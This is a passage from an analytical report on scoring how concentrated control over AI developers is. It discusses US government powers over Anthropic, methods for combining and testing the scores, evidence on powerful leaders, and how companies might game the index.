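#### How much the punishment could cost

A government has much more leverage over a developer if it can make other customers stop buying a product than if it can only decline to buy the product itself. Unless the appeals court changes its mind, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider bans that Lin struck down. Anthropic told her court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its two-year agreement with the department.

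The punishment did not make Anthropic drop its two limits, but it may have affected other decisions. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The note should therefore record that the government used this power, that Anthropic kept its limits anyway, and that courts partly reversed the punishment.

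The score should also record how long it took to reverse a government action. Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, but the appeals court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition. A developer could release and replace a model in that time.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, users temporarily lost access to Claude Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review describes the restriction as directed by the government. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards but gave the company no evidence or specifics. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

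The legal basis is unclear. The Cairo Review identifies no statute or formal order, and says that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised the decision. If an agency issued a binding order, the government used a veto. If officials asked and Anthropic agreed because it feared the consequences, they used the threat of punishment. If Anthropic agreed freely, the episode shows influence but none of the four powers. The written instruction, or a sworn account of what officials said would follow a refusal, would show which case applies. Until such evidence is available, the entry should read "government-directed, reported; legal basis unknown".

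An unknown legal basis also makes a court challenge harder, because a company can't argue that the government exceeded its power without knowing which power the government claims. By contrast, in the supply-chain dispute, Anthropic could hold Hegseth to the procedures in the laws he had cited.

Public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services alerted officials to the problem. Amazon's stake in Anthropic carries no ordinary votes, but a warning from its cloud division may have helped take one of Anthropic's models off the market.

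### Emergency production powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters. That reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so any entry for the act needs a date.

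No court has decided whether the act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Suppliers can generally refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet their regular terms of sale or if they do not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms and that Claude without them was a product it did not sell. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract, though that answer would be weaker if Anthropic had to retrain the model.

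Courts can quickly block the use of emergency powers. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his constitutional authority rather than a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

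The accord gives the government none of the four powers. An official cannot use it to appoint an auditor, stop a release or fine a company that ignores it. It could still influence the companies that signed it, because they want contracts and permits from the administration. If a signatory falsely told customers that it was complying, consumer-protection law might apply, but the government's power would come from that law.

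With these cases entered, the note beside the profiles would include the following.

| Measure | Power | Legal basis | Use | Can a court reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State director at ByteDance's subsidiary | Appoint a minority | 1% holding | One seat since 2021 | No known test |
| Registration before release in China | Veto | Rules of 2023 | Routine | Possible, but unlikely |
| Supply-chain label, older law | Punish | Section 3252 | Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, a court struck it down |
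| Supply-chain label, 2018 act | Punish | Supply Chain Security Act | Rare; Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, but judges upheld it |
| Fable 5 suspension | Unclear | Unknown | June 2026 | Depends on the legal basis |
| Emergency production orders | Compel | Act of 1950 | Reporting rule in 2023; threat in 2026 | Yes, untested for model terms |
| White House accord | None | None | Signed in 2026 | Nothing to reverse |

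### The debate on gradual nationalisation

The Cairo Review argues that the United States is already softly nationalising its AI developers, without buying them, and predicts that this will happen in stages. The government first learns what developers are doing through tests and reports, then gains influence over training runs and releases, and then becomes involved in daily operations through classified work and priority access. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing but created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Several AI executives reportedly now feel they are expected to provide this early access.

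Supporters of government power over developers see it as a public check on companies whose heads answer to almost nobody. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that courts must be able to review national security claims, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Hegseth made a similar point more bluntly when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do. Supporters can also point out that a president faces elections, as in the debate over a single public project.

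Opponents see control passing to the executive, which is only one branch of the public's government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* addresses a concern also raised in the argument about AI-enabled coups, that obedient systems could replace officials who might refuse an order. It proposes that Congress ban AI from some sensitive government uses, such as domestic intelligence and criminal investigation, unless Congress has approved the specific system by law. A gridlocked Congress could then leave the government unable to use helpful systems, a risk the Institute would reduce by exempting narrow AI systems and letting agencies develop and test others before approval.

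Much of the disagreement depends on whether the government is restraining a developer or freeing itself from a restraint. An agency that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model adds a check. In the Pentagon dispute, the department wanted to remove limits on its own use of Claude, and it also decided whether to punish the supplier that had set them. The argument for public oversight therefore supports the department less than it would support Congress or an independent regulator, though it doesn't follow that Anthropic is the right body to set the limits.

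### How the same power can raise or lower concentration

Suppose five equally important developers each have a sole owner, and the president gains the power to block any release. A release now needs two people's agreement at each developer, so the effective number there rises from 1 to 2. But the same president holds half of the power at all five. Across the industry he has a share of 1/2 and each owner has 1/10, so the effective number falls from 5 to

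N = 1 / (1/4 + 5/100) = 3.3.

Now suppose a block lasts only if an independent court agrees with it. The owner still has to want the release, but needs only the president or the court to permit it. The owner is pivotal unless they come first in the order, which gives them 2/3 of the power, and leaves the president and the court with 1/6 each. Across the industry, if one court hears every case, each owner has 2/15 and

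N = 1 / (2/36 + 5 × 4/225) = 6.9.

| Who decides on a release | Effective number at each developer | Effective number across all five |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | 1 | 5 |
| The owner, unless the president blocks it | 2 | 3.3 |
| The owner, unless the president and a court both block it | 2 | 6.9 |
| The president alone | 1 | 1 |

Judicial review roughly doubles the number across the industry, from 3.3 to 6.9, but doesn't change the number at each developer, so an analyst who looked at one company at a time would miss its effect. The increase disappears if judges always defer to the president on national security, because the court and the president then act as one player. Lin examined the government's reasons closely and found them to be a pretext, while the appeals court deferred largely to the president and the defence secretary on the balance of risks.

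## Combining the scores and testing them

The table below lists the codes that the evidence supports for each developer and programme, with brackets where a different reading would change a code. None of the state-led programmes in the table trained frontier models in late 2026.

| Developer or programme | Effective number of controllers | Institutionalisation | Succession | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
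| SpaceX | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 (reported) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (1 to 8) | 2 | Missing | 1 |
| OpenAI | 11 (1 if six directors form a bloc) | 1 (2 if the 2025 restructuring wiped out the 2023 defeat) | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 5 (1 if four founders form a bloc) | 2 (1 if the seventh director is not independent) | 2 | 1 |
| Microsoft | Over 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
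| Genesis Mission (US) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Missing | 2 (inferred) | Missing | 0 or 1 |

OpenAI's 11 counts every director of the OpenAI Foundation as an independent vote, but nine of them also sit on the company's board, so a bloc of six is plausible. Anthropic's 5 applies both to a full set of trustees, who choose most of the directors, and to the founders, who decide general shareholder votes. Microsoft has no large shareholder, so its board counts as self-appointing. Its row scores the parent company's chief executive, whom the board could dismiss but is not known to have tried to. The row serves mainly as a benchmark for a company without a dominant owner.

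Google DeepMind's range depends on how Alphabet's two founders vote, since each has about 26% of the votes. The effective number is 1 if Larry Page and Sergey Brin always vote together, and 2 if every decision needs both of them. If they judge each proposal separately and thousands of small holders share the other 48%, each founder is pivotal in a quarter of the joining orders. The small holders' squared shares of power add up to almost zero, so N = 1 / (1/16 + 1/16) = 8. No document requires the founders to vote together, but no public record shows them voting differently.

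### Should the four results become one number?

A single number attracts more attention than a row of four codes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on an index that has scored technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups suggested that the index's scores were easy to understand and report, and that campaigners found them useful.

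Kim and colleagues say that measuring power as a single number is a common mistake in this field. They also warn that a badly built index can hide failures and invite simplistic conclusions. The handbook they follow, from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, calls for a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the doubtful choices in an index one at a time to see whether the results still hold.

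Combining the results requires putting them on a common scale. Concentration values run from 0, for widely spread control, to 1, for control by a single party. The effective number N becomes 1/N, and a score s becomes 1 − s/3.

An invented developer, A, has an effective number of 1 and scores of 0 for institutionalisation, 1 for succession and 0 for contest. These convert to values of 1, 1, 0.67 and 1, with a mean of 0.92. A second invented developer, B, has an effective number of 5 and scores of 2, 1 and 1, which convert to 0.2, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, with a mean of 0.47. If B's five controllers always vote the same way, its first value rises from 0.2 to 1 and its mean rises to 0.67, even though its documents have not changed.

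| Invented developer | Mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B, with five independent controllers | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| B, with controllers who vote as one | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1 |

Taking the mean of the scores lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another at a constant rate. A developer whose head nobody can remove could offset that weakness by publishing a better succession rule. This is hard to defend if the head can ignore the rule.

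The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four values, gives extra weight to low values. A low value means dispersed control, so using it means assuming that one very good safeguard can nearly cancel three bad ones. A developer with a single value of 0 gets 0 overall. The United Nations' Human Development Index uses a geometric mean for the opposite reason. Low values are bad on that index, so the extra weight on them stops a country from fully offsetting bad health with high income.

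Taking the maximum means assuming that only the worst result matters. That suits someone who worries about a plotter looking for one gap, but improvements everywhere else don't change the score.

#### Does the ranking survive?

Applying the three rules to the real profiles gives the following results.

| Developer or programme | Mean | Geometric mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Meta, DeepSeek | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1 |
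| Genesis Mission, HUMAIN | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.58 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Microsoft | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |

SpaceX, Meta and DeepSeek are first or joint first under every rule, and Microsoft is last, or could tie with Google DeepMind if the missing succession score were a 3. The order of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on the rule and on how OpenAI is scored. OpenAI looks more concentrated under the mean, Anthropic looks slightly more concentrated under the geometric mean, and they tie under the maximum. Taking the geometric mean of openness (1 minus each value) and subtracting it from 1 makes OpenAI look more concentrated again, at 0.49 to 0.41. If OpenAI's institutionalisation score is 2 instead of 1, its ordinary mean drops to 0.36, below Anthropic's.

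Bloc voting changes the scores more than any of these formulas does. If six of the Foundation's directors vote together, OpenAI's mean rises from 0.44 to 0.67, the same as Genesis and HUMAIN. If four of Anthropic's founders vote together, its mean for general votes rises to 0.58.

Dividing scores by 3 also assumes that the levels are equally far apart. Munck and Verkuilen (2016), in *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, a Portuguese translation of their 2003 paper on an index of electoral democracy, divided scores by their maximum in the same way and admitted that almost any choice would be somewhat arbitrary. They moved the middle level of their clean elections scale because they decided it was much closer to the top than to the bottom. In the control profile, the largest gap is probably between 1, where the head controls the right or has beaten it, and 2, where someone independent holds it.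 Replacing the values 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 with 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0 leaves the order unchanged, with means of 0.95 for SpaceX, 0.70 for Genesis, 0.57 for OpenAI and 0.48 for Anthropic.

More seriously, the profile counts some facts more than once. If one person chooses most of the board, the effective number is 1 and the contest score is automatically 0. If that person is also the head, the institutionalisation and succession scores can't be above 1. Four high values at SpaceX therefore come largely from one fact, Elon Musk's votes. Leaving out the contest score lowers the mean to 0.78 for SpaceX, 0.36 for OpenAI and 0.29 for Anthropic, again without changing the order.

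The profile should therefore keep its four parts separate. A summary can say that control is more concentrated at SpaceX than at Anthropic, because every combining rule tried here gives that order. The 0.06-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to justify ranking one above the other in a published table.

### Would another coder get the same scores?

Nobody has yet scored these developers independently with the control profile, so its reliability is unknown. Two people could test it by reading the same documents, scoring every developer without talking to each other, and comparing the results.

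The share of identical codes is a poor summary of how well they agree, since two coders who guess will sometimes match. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the coders' observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if their codes were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and treated 0.667 as the lowest acceptable level for tentative ones.

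Suppose two coders score five developers for institutionalisation. The first gives 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0, and the second gives 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0. They differ once, by one level. Squaring each difference, so that bigger disagreements count for more, gives Dₒ = 1/5 = 0.2. The ten codes together contain two 0s, five 1s and three 2s, which make 45 possible pairs. Ten pairs combine 0 with 1, fifteen combine 1 with 2, and six combine 0 with 2, whose squared difference is 4. So

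Dₑ = (10 + 15 + 24) / 45 = 1.09,

and alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 1.09, or 0.82.

If the second coder had given the fourth developer a 0 instead of a 1, the two would still agree on four developers out of five, but alpha would fall to 0.4. Alpha is also lower when the scores vary little. If both coders gave four developers a 1, and one of them gave the fifth a 2, Dₒ and Dₑ would both be 0.2 and alpha would be 0. The coders would agree on 80% of the codes without showing that they can tell developers apart. This is a real risk here because most frontier developers score 1 or 2 for institutionalisation. Coders should widen the range by adding older cases with known outcomes, such as Hewlett-Packard in 2005.

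Coders also need to record their scores before they discuss them. For their electoral index, Munck and Verkuilen had one person code every country after months of research and consultation, then discussed the codes in group meetings until there was wide consensus. Discussion can correct mistakes, but if only one person codes at the start, there is no independent disagreement to measure.

Each published code should come with its source, the date, the sentence it relies on and the evidence grade used in tracing. It should also come with the next most plausible code and what would make that code correct. For Anthropic's institutionalisation score, the next most plausible code is 1, which would be correct if the founders can choose the seventh director.

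### What critics found wrong with Polity

The profile takes the subjects of its three scores from Polity, so Polity's known faults matter here. In a 2002 review of the main democracy indices, Munck and Verkuilen concluded that even the best had important weaknesses. They argued that Polity had clear coding rules but left out the right to vote, measured overlapping things under separate headings, and added up its components using a formula with no stated justification. Because the right to vote was left out, Switzerland had Polity's top score for over a century before women could vote in federal elections in 1971.

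The Polity team replied the same year in *Polity IV, 1800-1999* (Marshall, Gurr and colleagues, 2002), objecting that the review had left out the categories underlying the codes and so made the coding look as if it had no logic. This reply addresses criticism of how Polity derives its codes better than criticism of how it adds them up.

In *Double Take*, Gleditsch and Ward (1997) compared Polity's overall scores with their components and found that the scores mainly reflected limits on the chief executive. The components for recruitment and participation added almost nothing, although theories of democracy treat both as central. This is partly because executive constraints can contribute up to four of the ten points on Polity's democracy scale, while openness of recruitment can contribute only one.

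Succession and contest in the control profile both derive from Polity's recruitment items. If the same pattern held among AI developers, those two scores would add little to a combined number, which would depend almost entirely on institutionalisation. The scores would still be useful separately, because an analyst who wants to know what happens if Musk dies can learn something from a succession score that they can't learn from the right to remove him.

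Treier and Jackman (2008), in *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, treated a country's level of democracy as not directly observable and the Polity components as imperfect signs of it. This let them estimate how uncertain each country's score was. They found that the error was considerable and changed the results of studies that used Polity scores to explain other things. They also found that many researchers had trusted the scores too much.

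A committee of the US National Academies later listed poor sensitivity among the problems with existing democracy indicators, meaning that a scale can be too coarse to show a real change. The control profile has the same problem. Musk's share of SpaceX's votes could fall from 82% to 55% without changing any entry in the company's row, even though it would then be far easier to end his control by issuing new shares.

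### How V-Dem models disagreement

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg draws on more than 4,200 country experts. About five experts independently rate each country for each year. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns their ratings into estimates.

The model assumes that each country has a true level z on a continuous scale. A rater perceives z plus some error, then picks a category using her own thresholds. Suppose z is 1.6 and two raters both perceive it correctly. One rater's threshold for "mostly respected" is 1.4 and the other's is 1.8, so they give different ratings even though they see the country the same way. Averaging the ratings would treat this as disagreement about the facts.

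The model therefore estimates a set of thresholds and a measure of reliability for each rater. It gives less weight to raters whose codes bear little relation to the other raters' codes. It then produces an estimate of z with a range of uncertainty.

Estimating thresholds requires different experts to rate the same things. Most V-Dem experts know only one country well, so the project asks some of them to rate a second country over many years. It also gives experts anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that take no special knowledge to rate. If one expert consistently rates the imaginary countries lower than others do, the model can adjust her ratings of the real country.

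Pemstein and colleagues' model counts an unbroken run of identical ratings as one observation. If five experts gave Norway the top rating for 60 years, counting each year separately would make those experts look extraordinarily reliable. The researchers also tried making each year's estimate depend on the year before, but Germany's good scores after the war then pulled up its estimates for the years of the Holocaust.

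A dozen developers and a few coders would not supply enough ratings to fit V-Dem's full model, but some of its methods would still work. Coders could score invented developers such as A and B before real ones, which would show who is strict and who is lenient. Ten quarterly reports that all give Meta a 1 should count as one observation. A smoothing formula could hide the most important events, as it did for Germany, because they can happen quickly. OpenAI's board, for example, lost its contest with Sam Altman in five days.

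### Earlier scores for AI companies

Several groups have already graded AI companies, mostly on safety practices and disclosure. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using only what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored every indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. They released all 480 final scores with reasons.

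OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The two scorers had agreed on 363 codes, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. But if each of them gave a point about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half of the codes by chance. Correcting for this would give a figure of about 0.51, well under Krippendorff's minimum. That estimate is rough, but it suggests that even yes-or-no questions about companies require a lot of judgement.

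The rubric gives 0 both when a company has evidently not acted and when the scorers found no evidence that it had. This puts pressure on companies to publish, but the score doesn't distinguish a company that failed to act from one that disclosed nothing. The control profile marks the second case as "missing". The rubric can also inflate scores. The average for labelling AI-made audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that produced neither received full marks. The average for the eight companies that did produce them was 83.9%.

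Publishing the details also lets readers catch mistakes. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but its results section gives 22.9%. In the results, eleven companies score 0, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft share the top score of 66.7%. Even if the two remaining companies matched the leaders, the average would be only 20.8%, so the 17% is almost certainly right.

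The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies and 33 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. Independent experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and DeepSeek got an F. The governance grade is based partly on a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, so it is more relevant to control than a rubric about red-teaming. However, a letter grade doesn't identify who can dismiss the chief executive.

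These gradings and the control profile measure different things, so their results can differ. For example, Meta scored 66.7% on the White House commitments, well above average, even though Mark Zuckerberg can overrule everyone else at the company.

### What concentrated control predicts

Seawright and Collier (2013) distinguish four traditions for judging whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. One relies on close knowledge of cases, and a more pragmatic one is based on how well the measure works for the purpose at hand.

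The control profile does badly on its hardest case, OpenAI in November 2023. On 16 November, the day before the company's six-member board dismissed Altman, an analyst would have recorded an effective number of 6 and scores of 2, 2 and 1, which average 0.375, about the same as Anthropic now. Within a week Altman had defeated the board. The 2 for institutionalisation did reflect that the right was untested, but the average did not reflect how much actual control he had. This is a reason to avoid combining the results and to keep notes on staff, investors and suppliers beside the profile.

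#### Powerful chief executives

Research on other companies offers evidence about whether concentrated control affects results. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested whether a company's results vary more when one person makes the big decisions, because nobody else's views moderate that person's good and bad judgements. They used data on 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. Chief executives counted as more powerful if they had founded the company, held several top titles or were the only executive on the board. The study predicted each company's performance from its other characteristics and found that actual stock returns strayed further from the predictions under powerful chief executives.

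The number of controllers should matter because averaging independent judgments reduces error. If five people judge a proposal with independent errors of the same typical size and the group follows their average, its typical error is 1/√5, or 45%, of one person's. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, because they trained together and read the same things, the group's typical error is still 92% of one person's. The errors of Anthropic's seven founders may be similarly correlated, whatever their effective number.

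The finding is relevant to SpaceX and Meta, whose heads are founders and also chair the board. But it concerns share prices in ordinary industries, and young companies may have both volatile shares and powerful founders without one causing the other. A founder with his whole fortune in one company might also avoid risk. Research by Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari, reported in Board Agenda (2021), found that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns. Greater variability is a more serious problem for AI than for a portfolio of shares, because an investor can offset a bad result at one company with a good one elsewhere, but success at one AI developer does not undo a catastrophe caused by another's model.

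#### Companies with two classes of shares

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared companies that had two classes of voting shares with similar companies that had one, following both from when they listed on the stock market. At first, investors valued the companies with two classes more highly. That advantage faded within about six to nine years and then tended to become a disadvantage. Over the same period, the gap between the insiders' share of the votes and their economic stake tended to widen.

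This fits the argument that founders should have control while the company is young, when their vision matters most, but that this control should have a time limit. It applies most directly to SpaceX, which listed in 2026 and has no such limit. Alphabet and Meta have long passed nine years and remain among the world's most valuable companies, so the average is a poor guide to any one company. Market value also leaves out harm to people who own no shares, so a founder who delayed a profitable model for safety would look worse by this measure.

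#### Personalist regimes and nuclear weapons

In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks studied the decision to seek nuclear weapons, which is closer to the decision to start a dangerous training run. They combined data on which states had sought the weapons with data on types of dictatorship, and found that regimes dominated by one person were substantially more likely than other regimes to seek them. Earlier research had mostly compared democracies with dictatorships as a whole and found little difference. Way and Weeks argued that personal rulers want the weapons to protect themselves and have fewer colleagues who can object. The result held when they used different dates for the weapons programmes and different statistical methods.

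Only around 15 to 20 states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a few cases strongly affect the results. The study also concerns the decision to start a programme, which every frontier AI developer has already made, including those with many controllers. Commercial rivals also have a motive that states seeking a bomb did not. The study applies most closely to a state-led programme under a leader such as Saudi Arabia's crown prince, where the personalism index would be a better predictor than the programme's own scores.

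Together, the three studies give some support to the claim that a leader whom nobody can stop produces more extreme outcomes and takes on dangerous projects more readily. None of them measured the release, training or secret use of an AI model. The table has ten rows and there are few serious incidents that anyone can attribute to control, so a direct statistical test is years away.

### How a developer could game its scores

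Once scores affect a company's reputation, its lawyers will read the decision rules for ways to improve them. Suppose a founder's company has the same profile as SpaceX, with an effective number of 1 and scores of 1, 1 and 0. He puts his shares into a holding company whose seven members have one vote each, and gives the holding company the right to dismiss him. But all seven members work for him, and a separate agreement lets him expel any of them.

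A coder who read only the voting rule would record an effective number of 7 and scores of 2, 2 and 1. The mean would fall from 0.83 to 0.37, just below Anthropic's, even though the founder would have given up no control.

A head who can expel the members decides who holds the right to dismiss him, so the second question for institutionalisation brings that score back to 1. The succession score also returns to 1, because the members depend on him for their jobs. Attributing votes to whoever directs them restores the effective number of 1 and the contest score of 0. These corrections all require the membership agreement, and if the company keeps it secret, the entries should be recorded as missing.

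Other tricks exploit different parts of the method:

- Staging a dismissal. The head steps down for a year by arrangement and an ally takes over, which appears to earn a 3 for institutionalisation and another for succession. But a 3 for institutionalisation needs evidence of a real dispute. The note on control rights would show that the head had kept his votes throughout.
- Hiding a bad result. If an analyst averages only the known values, SpaceX could lower its mean from 0.83 to 0.78 by making its contest score impossible to determine. Reporting the range that a missing score could produce removes the benefit, because the upper end still assumes the worst.
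- Moving the work. A developer could keep an admirable board and transfer training to a subsidiary whose only director is the head. The first step in tracing, which looks for the company whose board can start or stop a training run, would catch this.
- Publishing an empty plan. A written succession procedure appears to turn a missing entry into a 2, but if the head can amend it alone the score is 1.

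None of these checks would detect a loyal group that has real legal independence but never uses it. Only votes, minutes or a dispute could reveal that. A developer may also improve its score by making a genuine change, and the decision rules should reward that even if the motive was good publicity.

### When to score again

For three of the four components in their electoral index, Munck and Verkuilen scored only election years and carried each score forward until something changed it. The same approach suits AI developers because control over them usually changes through identifiable events.

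| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Share issue, funding round or large sale | Effective number and contest, if a holder crosses half or two-thirds of the votes |
| Vacancy or appointment on a controlling board or trust | Effective number and institutionalisation |
| Attempt to remove the head, or a change of head | Institutionalisation and succession, immediately and a year later |
| Change to a charter, bylaw or trust agreement | All four results |
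| Death or departure of a controller | Effective number, contest and the note on control rights |

These thresholds avoid unnecessary work. SpaceX's two planned deals, if it pays for them in shares, would reduce Musk's voting power by less than a percentage point and change no score. DeepSeek's funding round requires a new trace, because a large enough sale of new shares could end Liang Wenfeng's majority. A full check once a year would find changes that nobody announced, such as xAI's decision in 2024 to give up its public-benefit status.

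Analysts should keep old codes and distinguish corrections from changes in the world. If they discovered that Anthropic's charter already let the founders pick the seventh director, they should correct the record by applying the lower score from the date that provision took effect. If the company amended its charter to give the founders that power, the score should change on the date of the amendment.
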